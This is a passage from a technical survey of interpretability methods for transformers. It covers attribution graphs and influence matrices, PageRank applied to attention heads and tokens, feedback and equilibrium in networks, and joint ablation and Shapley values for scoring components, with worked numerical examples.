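In the "Aunt Sally" example, one set of heads carried information from "Aunt" to "Sally", which then had features for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to tokens with those features. Kamath and colleagues tested this by reducing the features only where these heads computed their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3–10% of the model's heads, but needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the rest. They suspect other heads had been compensating, as in the Hydra effect.

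The new method also measures how much each head contributes to each edge. Chains of heads can connect two distant features, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by placing features in the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. With this placement, however, effects through MLP layers are no longer linear, and edges through those layers may apply only to the prompt being studied.

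Crediting individual heads helped explain how the model judged whether a banana is yellow or red. The features on "banana" that led to a yes or no answer were similar in both cases, so they did not explain why the answers differed. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they didn't match. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads helped to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

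The formula explains attention scores but not attention weights. The softmax computes each token's weight from the scores of all the tokens, so a head may attend to a token mainly because the others have low scores. The shares for those other tokens are also available, but the researchers have to look through them by hand.

### Adding up every path

An edge measures only the direct effect of one node on another. Ameisen and colleagues add up the strengths of all the paths between each pair of nodes to find out which nodes matter most for the output. They first replace each edge weight with its absolute value, then divide it by the sum of the absolute weights on all edges into the same target node. Let $A$ now be the matrix of these normalised weights, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Each entry is the share of the target's input that comes directly from the source.

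Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, derive the rest one step at a time. The strength of a two-step path from $s$ through $m$ to $t$ is the product of its two edges. Adding up the paths through every possible $m$ gives

$$\sum_m A_{tm} A_{ms} = (A^2)_{ts}$$

so $A^2$ contains the strengths of all two-step paths, $A^3$ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix is their sum, $B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$, which ends after a finite number of terms because the graph has no loops. Multiplying $I + B$ by $I - A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, cancels every term except $I$:

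$$(I - A)(I + A + A^2 + \cdots) = I$$

It follows that

$$B = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

A computer can therefore find the total over all paths without listing them.

For the small network with $p = 2$, the graph includes only P, R and the output $y$, because Q is inactive. The output receives 2 from P and −1 from R, which become shares of 2/3 and 1/3. R receives all its input from P, a share of 1. With rows and columns in the order P, R, $y$,

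$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac{2}{3} & \tfrac{1}{3} & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac{1}{3} & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & \tfrac{1}{3} & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and $A^3$ is zero. The bottom row of $B$ gives the influence on the output. P has 2/3 directly and 1/3 through R, a total of 1, and R has 1/3.

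The path through R adds to P's influence here, although it lowers the output. With signs kept and no normalisation, P adds 2 directly and takes away 1 through R, for a total of 2 − 1 = 1. This total equals P's influence only by coincidence. Influence is a share, and P gets all of it because everything in the network starts from P, while the signed total is an amount of output. If R cancelled all of P's contribution instead of half, P's influence would still be 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, but the signed total would be zero.

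Influence therefore measures how much of the activity leading to an output passes through a node, whether the node helps or harms that output. This helps researchers choose which nodes to examine without overlooking suppressors. It is less useful for predicting what would happen without the node. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative, but that would remove R from the calculation.

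### Pruning the graph

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues use $B$ to prune it. They score each node by its influence on the possible next tokens, weighted by the probabilities of those tokens, and keep the highest-scoring nodes that account for about 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge as its normalised weight times the influence of the node it leads to, and keep the highest-scoring edges that account for about 98% of the total. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

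The paper's thresholds were chosen by hand. For another acronym prompt, the paper reports how the graph changes with the node threshold. The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input the remaining graph accounts for.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% removes three-quarters of the nodes, which makes the graph much easier to read but also discards many small contributions. In the small network, P has three-quarters of the combined score and R has a quarter. The published procedure keeps nodes only while the running total stays within the threshold, so at 80% it would keep P and drop R, the suppressor.

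### Testing the graph on the real model

A graph describes the corrected imitation of the model, so it has to be tested on the model itself. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graph and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's influence in the graph predicted the change better than its direct edge to the output or its activation did. They also compared one feature's influence on another with the measured effect of ablating the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72.

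These tests are easier to pass than they seem. The researchers froze the attention weights during the interventions, so the results don't cover effects that work by changing attention. Freezing them also makes an intervention almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because the edge was computed from the same fixed weights. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is whether the later effects occur. If A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A should weaken C as well.

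Predictions several layers ahead were less reliable. When the team made the same change in the model and the imitation, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew with each layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions. The frozen normalisation may be part of the reason, since the imitation cannot rescale its stream when an intervention changes the stream's length.

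For the addition problem 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. To test this, the researchers reversed the features for the final 6. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9, which supports the idea of separate paths. But reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, while adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92.

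The case studies often set features to negative multiples of their normal values because setting them to zero had too little effect. They also used the range of layers where the intervention worked best. Both choices make an effect more likely to appear, so these experiments are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

The method fails on some prompts. When a user disguised a request for malicious code with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for declining to answer. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin. The backup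 Q is missing from the graph of the small network because it is also inactive.

### Attribution graphs in 2026

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a free library for building these graphs in open-weight models. Researchers from five organisations have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website where users can explore the graphs.

Liu and colleagues use the graphs to update facts in a model. They build a graph for the old answer, prune it with the influence matrix, and select the features that are active on the last token of the subject. They then train only what those features write, until the model gives the new answer. They report that general performance held up after 3,000 successive edits, whereas other editing methods increasingly damaged the model. This result suggests that the selected features are good places to intervene,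 but it is only indirect evidence that the influence scores are right, because training other features might also have worked.

In Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, about half of the selected nodes were at the last token of the prompt. Together with those at the last token of the subject, they made up more than three-quarters of the graph. Causal tracing had found the same two sites in GPT-2 XL. Some of the concentration at the end of the prompt is expected, though, because the backward tracing starts there.

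*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extended the method to models that generate images from random noise in several steps. Each graph explains the input to one feature at one position in the image and one step. Building a graph takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on a high-end processor. The researchers tested ten interventions by showing people pairs of images without saying which had been altered. With the same number of features changed, changing those chosen from the graph corrected a model's habitual choice of colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active together with the target.

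The blind labelling improves on researchers judging their own interventions, although five of the ten experiments had only one human labeller. The examples came from an exploratory search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so they show that the method can find useful interventions but don't show how often it does.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the interpretation, which earlier researchers had mostly done by hand. They built graphs of ordinary MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using the rules from *RelP* instead of a transcoder. For each neuron, they computed how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. They then grouped neurons with similar values on both measures and had language models describe the groups.

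On questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, the groups included one for Texas and one that promotes "Austin", as in earlier graphs that people had interpreted. To score a description, Arora and colleagues had a language model use it to predict the group's numbers, then correlated the predictions with the true values. For the inputs, automatic descriptions scored 0.77 on average and human ones 0.78. For the effects on the output, the automatic ones scored 0.81 and the human ones 0.65. The pipeline generates several descriptions and keeps the best-scoring one, which probably explains part of their lead on output effects.

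## What is missing without feedback and equilibrium

In a transformer's forward pass, no signal returns to the component that sent it. Many other systems have feedback. When one of them loses a part, the remaining parts adjust to one another until the system settles, and the importance of the lost part is the difference between the steady states before and after the loss. A forward pass doesn't settle into a steady state, so an ablation score can't measure this difference. For the same reason, some ranking methods borrowed from the study of networks with loops can't be used on a forward pass.

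### A loop that settles

A heated room makes a simple invented example. Let $y$ be the temperature on some scale, $a$ the warmth from the sun, $T$ the thermostat's setting and $g$ the strength of the heater's response when the room is too cold:

$$y = a + g(T - y)$$

With $a = T = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the room settles at $y = 1$ and the heater does nothing. Without the sun, the equation becomes $y = 0.5(1 - y)$, which gives $y = 1/3$. Removing $a$ therefore lowers $y$ by 2/3.

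The same number comes from following the heater's responses one at a time. The loss of the sun first lowers $y$ by 1, and the heater makes up for half of that. But the extra warmth reduces the shortfall, so the heater gives back half of its response, and so on:

$$1 - 0.5 + 0.25 - 0.125 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5} = \frac{2}{3}$$

A chain of layers could also make these corrections, with each layer running only once. The first layer outputs $y_0 = a$, and every later layer computes $y_k = a + g(T - y_{k-1})$. Every layer outputs 1 when $a = 1$, but when $a = 0$ the final output depends on the number of layers.

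| Corrections | Output without $a$ | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Loop that settles | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Each of these drops is exact for its own network. But adding a second correction raises the importance of $a$ by half, even though the new layer changes nothing in the normal run.

A system with feedback may never settle into equilibrium. With $g = 2$, the drops are 1, −1, 3 and −5, and they keep growing in size, although the equation still has a solution with a drop of 1/3. A loop with thresholds can also have several steady states, so the effect of a removal may depend on where the system started. A network without loops avoids both problems, because every ablation has one definite result.

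### One response per layer

When an experimenter ablates a head in layer 10, the outputs of layers 1 to 9 stay exactly the same. These layers cannot compensate because they receive no information about the ablation. Later layers can compensate, as they do in the Hydra effect, but each runs only once, and training has already fixed the function it computes.

A transformer layer has no target state for the residual stream, so it does not correct every departure from normal, whatever the cause, as a thermostat does. When an earlier component's contribution is missing, the layer may restore it, leave the loss uncorrected or add an error of its own, depending on what it learned from the activations of the intact network. Normalisation restores the length of the stream but not its direction, so nothing in the architecture guarantees that activations return to normal.

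Late heads also have few layers after them that could respond, so a difference between two heads' total effects may be partly due to their positions in the network.

### Rankings that need a loop

Eigenvector centrality, a standard measure from network science, treats a person as important if she has connections to important people. The definition is circular, but it has a solution. If $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from $i$ to $j$, the scores $x$ must satisfy

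$$x_i = \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \text{or} \qquad Wx = \lambda x$$

so they form an eigenvector of $W$ with a nonzero eigenvalue $\lambda$. For a neural network, the corresponding idea is that a component is important if it feeds important components.

This fails in a network without loops. Each entry of $W^k$ is a sum over all the paths of $k$ steps from one component to another. A loop-free network with $n$ components has no path of $n$ steps, so $W^n = 0$. If $Wx = \lambda x$ and $x$ is not zero, then $\lambda^n x = W^n x = 0$, so $\lambda$ must be zero. Every eigenvalue is therefore zero, so the formula for the scores would divide by zero.

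In the small network of P, R and the output $y$, P supplies 2/3 of the output's input, R supplies 1/3, and P supplies all of R's input. Each component starts with a score of 1, and we repeatedly replace its score with the weighted sum of the scores of the components it feeds. The scores for P, R and $y$ become 5/3, 1/3 and 0, then 1/3, 0 and 0, and then all zero, so they never settle into a ranking.

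Adding up the rounds works if they start from the output alone, and it gives the totals in the influence matrix. The series ends at the longest path in a system without loops, but with loops it can go on forever and converges only if the loops are weak enough. For the heated room, the series adds up to 2/3.

### PageRank on attention heads

PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages, is a version of eigenvector centrality that always has a solution. It imagines a surfer who follows a link with probability $\alpha$, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a page drawn from a distribution $u$. If $M_{ij}$ is the probability that a link leads from page $i$ to page $j$, the scores are the shares of time the surfer spends on each page in the long run:

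$$\pi = \alpha\, \pi M + (1 - \alpha)\, u$$

Gui and Xiao (2023), in *HiFi*, used PageRank to choose which heads of BERT to fine-tune for a new task. Using about 300 examples, they counted how many of the largest singular values of each head's output make up 90% of the total, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in that output. They also measured how strongly the outputs of each pair of heads in a layer vary together. Within each layer, PageRank's random surfer moves from one head to another with a probability proportional to the absolute covariance $r$ of their outputs.

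This graph links every pair of heads in both directions. But heads in the same layer run in parallel, and none receives another's output. PageRank can find an equilibrium here only because the graph's links represent similarity instead of influence. High similarity may even mean a head is easy to replace.

The equilibrium also adds nothing to the ranking if the surfer never jumps, because adding up each row of the covariance table gives the same order. Since $r$ is the same in both directions, the surfer's long-run time on each head is proportional to that head's total covariance $s_h = \sum_{h'} r_{hh'}$. At those proportions, the flow from $h$ to $h'$ is $s_h \cdot r_{hh'}/s_h = r_{hh'}$, which equals the flow back, so the proportions stay the same. If three heads have pairwise covariances of 3, 1 and 1, their totals are 4, 4 and 2, and their long-run shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

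Gui and Xiao use the count of independent patterns only to set the starting scores, which do not affect PageRank's limit. Their calculation stopped after fewer than 12 rounds, however, and stopping early can leave traces of the starting scores in the result. Their printed formula also applies the transition matrix in the wrong direction, so each head takes an average of the other heads' scores, and repeated averaging gives every head the same score in the limit. They do not discuss either problem, and their code may differ from the formula.

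They tuned three of the 16 heads in each layer and used the average score on a collection of language tasks to compare ways of choosing those heads.

| Heads tuned | Average score |
|---|---|
| Highest PageRank | 84.7 |
| Most independent patterns | 84.1 |
| Strongest covariance | 83.8 |
| Lowest PageRank | 83.7 |
| Fewest independent patterns | 83.4 |
| Random | 82.4 |

Random heads did 1.3 points worse than the heads PageRank ranked lowest, a larger gap than the one between the top and bottom of the ranking. If PageRank ordered heads by usefulness, random heads should have done better than the lowest-ranked ones, so the comparison is weak evidence that PageRank measures how important a head is. The method still works well for fine-tuning. Tuning 4.2% of the parameters scored 82.3 on the separate test data, compared with 82.0 for tuning all of them.

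### Attention as a random walk

Other researchers apply PageRank to tokens. A head's attention weights at each position add up to 1, so they can serve as the probabilities of moving from that token to each of the others. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025) do this in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* for models that process images, where every patch can attend to every other. They argue that direct attention is not enough, because a patch that receives little attention may still matter to patches that receive a lot.

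To test their scores, they masked the highest-scoring patches first and measured how much of the model's accuracy remained, averaged over the masking steps. Lower results are better. In one model family, the result was 0.64 with PageRank, 0.71 with total direct attention and 0.89 with random patches. In another, PageRank and direct attention were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.27. The indirect paths therefore add some information, but PageRank follows them by applying the same attention matrix repeatedly, whereas the model uses each matrix once before moving to a layer with a different one.

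Language models usually have a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. A long walk then always ends at the same place. Take three tokens, each dividing its attention equally among the tokens it can see:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 \end{pmatrix}$$

A walker who starts at the third token is at the first with probability 0.33 after one step, 0.61 after two and 0.79 after three. The walker can never leave the first token, because that token attends only to itself. With any positive weights, all the probability is on the first token in the limit, regardless of the text. This is because, if every token gives the first one a weight of at least $\varepsilon$, the probability of being anywhere else after $k$ steps is at most $(1 - \varepsilon)^k$, which shrinks to zero.

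Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a similar result when each layer has its own attention matrix. In a network made only of attention layers with bounded weights, the share of the first token in every token's context approaches 1 exponentially as the number of layers grows. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens slows this down but does not prevent it. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives an exact formula for equal attention over a long prompt. After $H$ layers, the influence of a token at position $x$, with 0 for the start and 1 for the end, has the density

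$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

Integrating this shows that the first tenth of the prompt has 10% of the influence after one layer, 33% after two, 60% after three and 80% after four.

Real transformers do not collapse like this, partly because the residual stream also carries each token's own content upwards. According to *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), collapse is not inevitable once residual connections are included, but depends on how much mixing the attention layers do in total. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the paper's calculation reduced the average gap between predicted and measured influence by about 85%, compared with calculations that ignored the residual connections or gave them a fixed weight.

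Reversing the walk puts all the probability on the last token in the limit. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2025) uses this direction in *Beyond Parallelism*, where he models each head as a graph in which information moves from a token to the tokens that attend to it. He takes the result from *What makes a good feedforward computational graph?* (2025). The limit therefore puts all the importance on either the first token or the last, depending only on the direction the researcher chooses.

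In *PR-XAI*, Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026) recognise this problem and apply their token scores only to models without a causal mask. Even in those models, signals run one way from layer to layer, so the researchers add a backward link for every forward one. The backward links correspond to nothing in the forward pass, so the equilibrium describes no process in the model, but the scores are still good at finding influential words. When the researchers masked the highest-scoring words in short film reviews, the probability of the model's prediction fell by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.405 for the best competing method. Their method also led on three of the other four datasets.

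### What damping adds

The random jumps in PageRank, known as damping, keep the walker from getting stuck and guarantee a single steady state. But they require choosing how often the walker jumps and where she lands, which the network does not determine. Both choices affect the scores of the three tokens above.

| Probability of following attention | Where the jumps land | First token | Second token | Third token |
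|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no jumps) | | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | Any token | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | Any token | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | Third token | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Sending the jumps to the third token instead of any token reverses the order of the second and third.

Damping also makes PageRank usable on a loop-free graph of components. If the walk goes backwards from the output and every jump returns there, the scores are the influence totals with each path of $k$ steps weighted by $\alpha^k$. In the small network with $\alpha = 0.85$, P's total falls from 1 to 0.81 and R's from 0.33 to 0.28, so the order stays the same. But in a deeper network, a component that supplies everything through ten-step paths would score only 0.20, below the 0.26 for one that supplies 30% of the output's input directly. There is no general reason to think that an early component matters less because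 its signal passes through more layers.

A language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes up a lot of memory on long texts. To save memory, Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, score the tokens with a damped walk and delete the lowest-scoring ones. Their jumps favour recent tokens, they stop the walk after a fixed number of steps, and they keep the first few tokens regardless of score. These choices keep the scores from collapsing onto the start of the text.

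In one version of Kim and Park's method, two tokens are strongly linked if the same recent tokens attend to both. These links are symmetric, so the argument about total covariance applies again. Without jumps, the steady state is proportional to the total attention each token receives from the recent ones. This is the kind of direct measure that Kim and Park set out to improve on, so any advantage must come from the jumps, from stopping early or from their other adjustments, such as weighting each token by the size of its value vector.

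With 90% of the stored tokens deleted, their main version scored 36.9 on a set of long-text tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 35.8 for the best competing method and 45.4 with nothing deleted. With Gemma-3-12B, one competing method did better than both of their versions.

### Networks that recover or settle

A stack of layers can still learn to correct errors. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLP layers on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then tested them on sequences with some of the numbers corrupted. The training data contained no corrupted sequences, but the models often continued them correctly. In the first layer of a ten-layer model, patching in activations from the clean run had about 20 times as much effect at corrupted positions as at clean ones. A few layers later, patching had more effect at clean positions,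 and near the last layer almost all the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction.

In successful runs, the activations at that position were closer to their normal values. At a given level of corruption, this closeness distinguished successes from failures well (0.80 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This resembles a return to equilibrium, with each layer making one further correction. Ablating four, six or all eight heads in a single layer also left accuracy close to normal on average, but one layer could still matter a great deal because the results were averaged over layers.

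Recovery was limited, with accuracy falling steadily as the researchers corrupted more of the input. Further training on moderately corrupted sequences raised the corruption level at which the model still got half the answers right from 40% to 90%, so the ability to recover depends on what the model has learned. A simple number sequence also shows its rule many times, so the model can ignore some wrong numbers without repairing anything.

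Some networks do settle. Deep equilibrium models, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019, apply the same layer $f$ to an input $x$ until the output stops changing, so that $z = f(z, x)$. The gradient then takes every round of the loop into account:

$$\frac{dz}{dx} = \left(I - \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

For the heated room, $\partial f/\partial y = -0.5$ and $\partial f/\partial a = 1$, which gives 2/3 again. Ablating a head in such a model would mean removing it from every repetition and solving the equation again. The score would then be the difference between the steady states with and without the head, if the layer still settles without it.

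An ordinary language model gets feedback when it writes more than one token. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so damage in a high layer can affect the lowest layers in a later pass. This happens only if the ablation changes the chosen token, which may then change everything that follows. Otherwise, the layers below the ablated head receive exactly the same input as before.

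An ablation score for a model that writes out its reasoning therefore depends on whether the text stays fixed. A researcher can ablate a head and measure the loss on text that the intact model wrote, which excludes this feedback. She can also let the ablated model write its own reasoning, usually many times because sampling is random, and compare the final answers. Suppose an ablation raises the risk of a fatal mistake from 0.1% to 1% per token. The loss on fixed text might barely change, but the chance of writing 300 tokens without such a mistake falls from 74% to 5%. This may partly explain why Mishra's reasoning models lost accuracy so quickly when he removed heads.

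Feedback through text can also repair damage, since a model may correct a mistake in its own reasoning. But nothing brings the process to a steady state. The text keeps growing, so every pass has a different input, and generation ends when the model produces a stop token or reaches a length limit.

### Prices as gradients

An essay titled *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop* compares gradients in a network with prices in a market. One firm turns natural gas into ethylene, a second turns ethylene into polyethylene, and a third makes plastic containers from the polyethylene. If the third firm makes $f(b)$ containers from an amount $b$ of polyethylene, its profit is $p_{\text{out}} f(b) - p_{\text{in}} b$. It buys polyethylene until one more unit no longer raises its profit, which means that

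$$p_{\text{in}} = p_{\text{out}}\, f'(b)$$

At equilibrium, the price of each intermediate good measures how much a little more of it would add to the value of the final product. For example, if one more kilogram of ethylene yields 0.8 kilograms of polyethylene, and one more kilogram of polyethylene yields 0.9 kilograms of containers, then a kilogram of ethylene costs 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 times as much as a kilogram of containers. Multiplying the yields in this way is an application of the chain rule, which computers use to calculate gradients.

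The essay adds that markets and neural networks are more alike in their mathematics than in their causal structure. At equilibrium it is hard to say which price determines which, and a market away from equilibrium behaves more like an unusual form of gradient descent. In a neural network the direction of causation is clear, and a single forward and backward pass gives the exact gradient without having to reach an equilibrium.

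The market analogy is also weakest in describing what happens after a component is removed, where it would be most useful for importance scores. When a supplier closes, prices change, other suppliers expand and buyers look for substitutes. After an ablation, a researcher can compute new gradients, but the components don't adjust to them unless she retrains the network. The closest counterpart to a market's recovery is therefore retraining after pruning, as in Voita and colleagues' translation models, where the remaining heads took over some of the lost functions.

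Even at equilibrium, a good's price is a poor guide to how much harm losing it completely would do. Water is cheap because one more litre is worth little to most buyers, but a city could not do without it. Similarly, gradients measure the effect of small changes, so they underestimate the importance of heads with saturated attention.

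## Scoring components in groups

Most importance scores come from changing one component while the others keep working. This can mislead, as an example with two heads shows. Suppose a network scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and it gives the wrong answer when heads A and B are both removed. In one version of the network, either head is enough for the right answer, while in the other version the network needs both.

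| | Drop without A | Drop without B | Sum of single drops | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both heads are needed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If either of two heads is enough on its own, removing just one doesn't lower performance, so both get a score of zero. Deleting both on the basis of these scores would break the network. The name mover heads in GPT-2 small and their backups come close to this case. If both heads are necessary, removing either one causes the full drop in performance, so their scores add up to twice the drop from removing both.

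Joint ablation, which removes several components at once, distinguishes the two cases. The joint drop minus the sum of the single drops is 1 for the redundant heads and −1 for the heads that depend on each other, and it would be zero for heads with separate effects. The compute needed to test every pair grows quickly with the number of heads, and a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs.

### Redundancy in small transformers

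*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compared gradient scores with ablation in four-layer transformers with four heads per layer. Ye trained them to reverse or sort lists of three to seven integers, then tested them on longer lists. Ye used ten random starting points for sorting and nine for reversal.

For each of the 16 heads and four MLP layers, Ye measured the drop in accuracy under mean ablation. His gradient score was the average size of the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the component's weights:

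$$G_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_i}}\,\big\lVert \nabla_{W_i} L \big\rVert\right]$$

$W_i$ stands for the weights that determine what the component writes to the residual stream, and $N_i$ is the number of these weights. The rank correlation between the two scores averaged 0.72 on reversal but 0.27 on sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across networks. Zero ablation gave similar averages of 0.73 and 0.34.

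Ye calls a component a gradient bloat if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation. In the sorting networks, removing one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. He concludes that they form a redundant circuit, in which each component can make up for the loss of another.

The paper describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this ratio divides the joint drop by the average single drop. The individual results predict a joint drop equal to the sum of the single drops. Ye does not report how many components each joint ablation removed, but he counted 35 such heads across the ten sorting networks. If each joint ablation removed 3.5 heads, the average per network, the single drops would add up to about 11 points, and the joint drop would be about four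 times as large.

The effect also varied greatly between networks. In one, removing single components slightly raised accuracy on average, but removing them together cut it from 73% to zero. In another, removing single components lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 14 points, less than twice as much.

Part of the contrast follows from the definition, since a component needs a low ablation rank to count as a bloat. Measuring accuracy can also make independent effects look like an interaction. Suppose the right token leads by 3 logits and two heads each contribute 2 to that lead. Removing one head leaves a lead of 1, so the answer is still right, but removing both leaves −1, so it is wrong. The effects on the logits add up, and neither head's contribution changes when the other is removed, but accuracy falls only when both are removed. To tell this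 apart from self-repair, a researcher would have to measure the joint ablations in logits as well.

Ye treats the high gradient ranks of these components as errors, but his own results make this doubtful. In the sorting networks, removing the two most extreme bloats lowered performance by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 points for the two components that the gradient most underrated. By this measure, the gradient's higher ranking of the bloats was correct, although the results varied widely. On the reversal task, removing the bloats had the smaller effect, a drop of 10.1 points compared with 36.4 for the underrated components.

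These results are weak evidence about Michel's score, which multiplies a head's output by the gradient with respect to that output. For a head with a single weight $w$, an input $x$ and an output $a = wx$, Ye's score is $|xg|$ and Michel's is $|wxg|$, where $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to $a$. If $w$ is close to zero, the head's output and Michel's score are also close to zero, but Ye's score can still be large.

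Gradients in the sorting networks were also more than three times as large in the second layer as in the last. This difference alone raises early heads in Ye's ranking, an effect that Michel's normalisation within each layer would remove. Ye leaves pretrained models such as GPT-2 to future work, so we don't yet know whether the pattern extends beyond tiny networks with two artificial tasks.

### Dividing credit with the Shapley value

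In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members. To apply it to a network with $n$ components, let $V(S)$ be the network's performance when only the components in the set $S$ work and the rest are ablated. Start with everything ablated and switch the components on one at a time in random order. A component's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises performance when it joins:

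$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

If either head, A or B, is enough, adding the first one raises performance from 0 to 1, and adding the second has no effect. If both are needed, the whole increase comes when the second is added. Each head is added first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so each scores 1/2 in both cases.

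Unlike the performance drops from removing components one at a time, Shapley values always add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and the fully ablated one. A component that never affects performance gets zero, and two interchangeable components get equal values. Values computed on separate sets of inputs can also be added up. The Shapley value is the only rule with all these properties.

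In the small network of P, Q and R, P adds 2 to the output if it joins first. Its contribution falls by 0.75 if the backup Q has already joined and by 1 if the suppressor R has. Q joins before P in half of the orders, and so does R, so P's value is 2 − 0.375 − 0.5 = 1.125.

| Component | Drop when removed alone | Direct contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.25 | 2 | 1.125 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
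| R | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Sum | −0.75 | 1 | 1 |

Q did nothing in the normal run, but it gets a third as much credit as P because the Shapley value counts what components would do in damaged versions of the network.

Because it averages over all these versions, the value also hides whether components are redundant or need each other. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses an approximation that shows how this happens:

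$$\phi_i \approx \Delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne i} \Delta_{ij}$$

If $V = 0$ when everything is ablated, $\Delta_i = V(\{i\})$ is what a component achieves alone, and $\Delta_{ij} = V(\{i,j\}) - V(\{i\}) - V(\{j\})$ is what a pair adds beyond that. The formula gives 1 − 1/2 for the redundant heads and 0 + 1/2 for the heads that work only together. Both results are 1/2, but the pair terms have opposite signs, so reporting them separately distinguishes the two cases. The paper computes its terms from the entropy of the heads' attention patterns, a measure of how varied they are, so its scores do not measure the damage from an ablation.

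### Sampling the orders

Exact Shapley values require a run for every subset of the components, so they are practical only for a few components at a time. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses them to divide one head's importance among its query, key and value, which requires $2^3 = 8$ runs. Ye's networks, with 20 components each, would require about a million. For larger networks, researchers average each component's contribution over a random sample of the orders in which components can be added.

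In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. They used mean ablation to remove the filters in random order and recorded the change in accuracy at each step.

Two shortcuts each made this about ten times faster. The first was to stop each sequence of removals once the network had become useless, and count every later change as zero. The second was to track a confidence interval for each filter's value and keep sampling only the filters whose interval contained the 100th-highest value, since the others were already clearly inside or outside the top 100. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses the second shortcut.

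Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Bringing accuracy down to chance took the removal of about twice as many filters when they were chosen by neuron conductance, a score based on integrated gradients.

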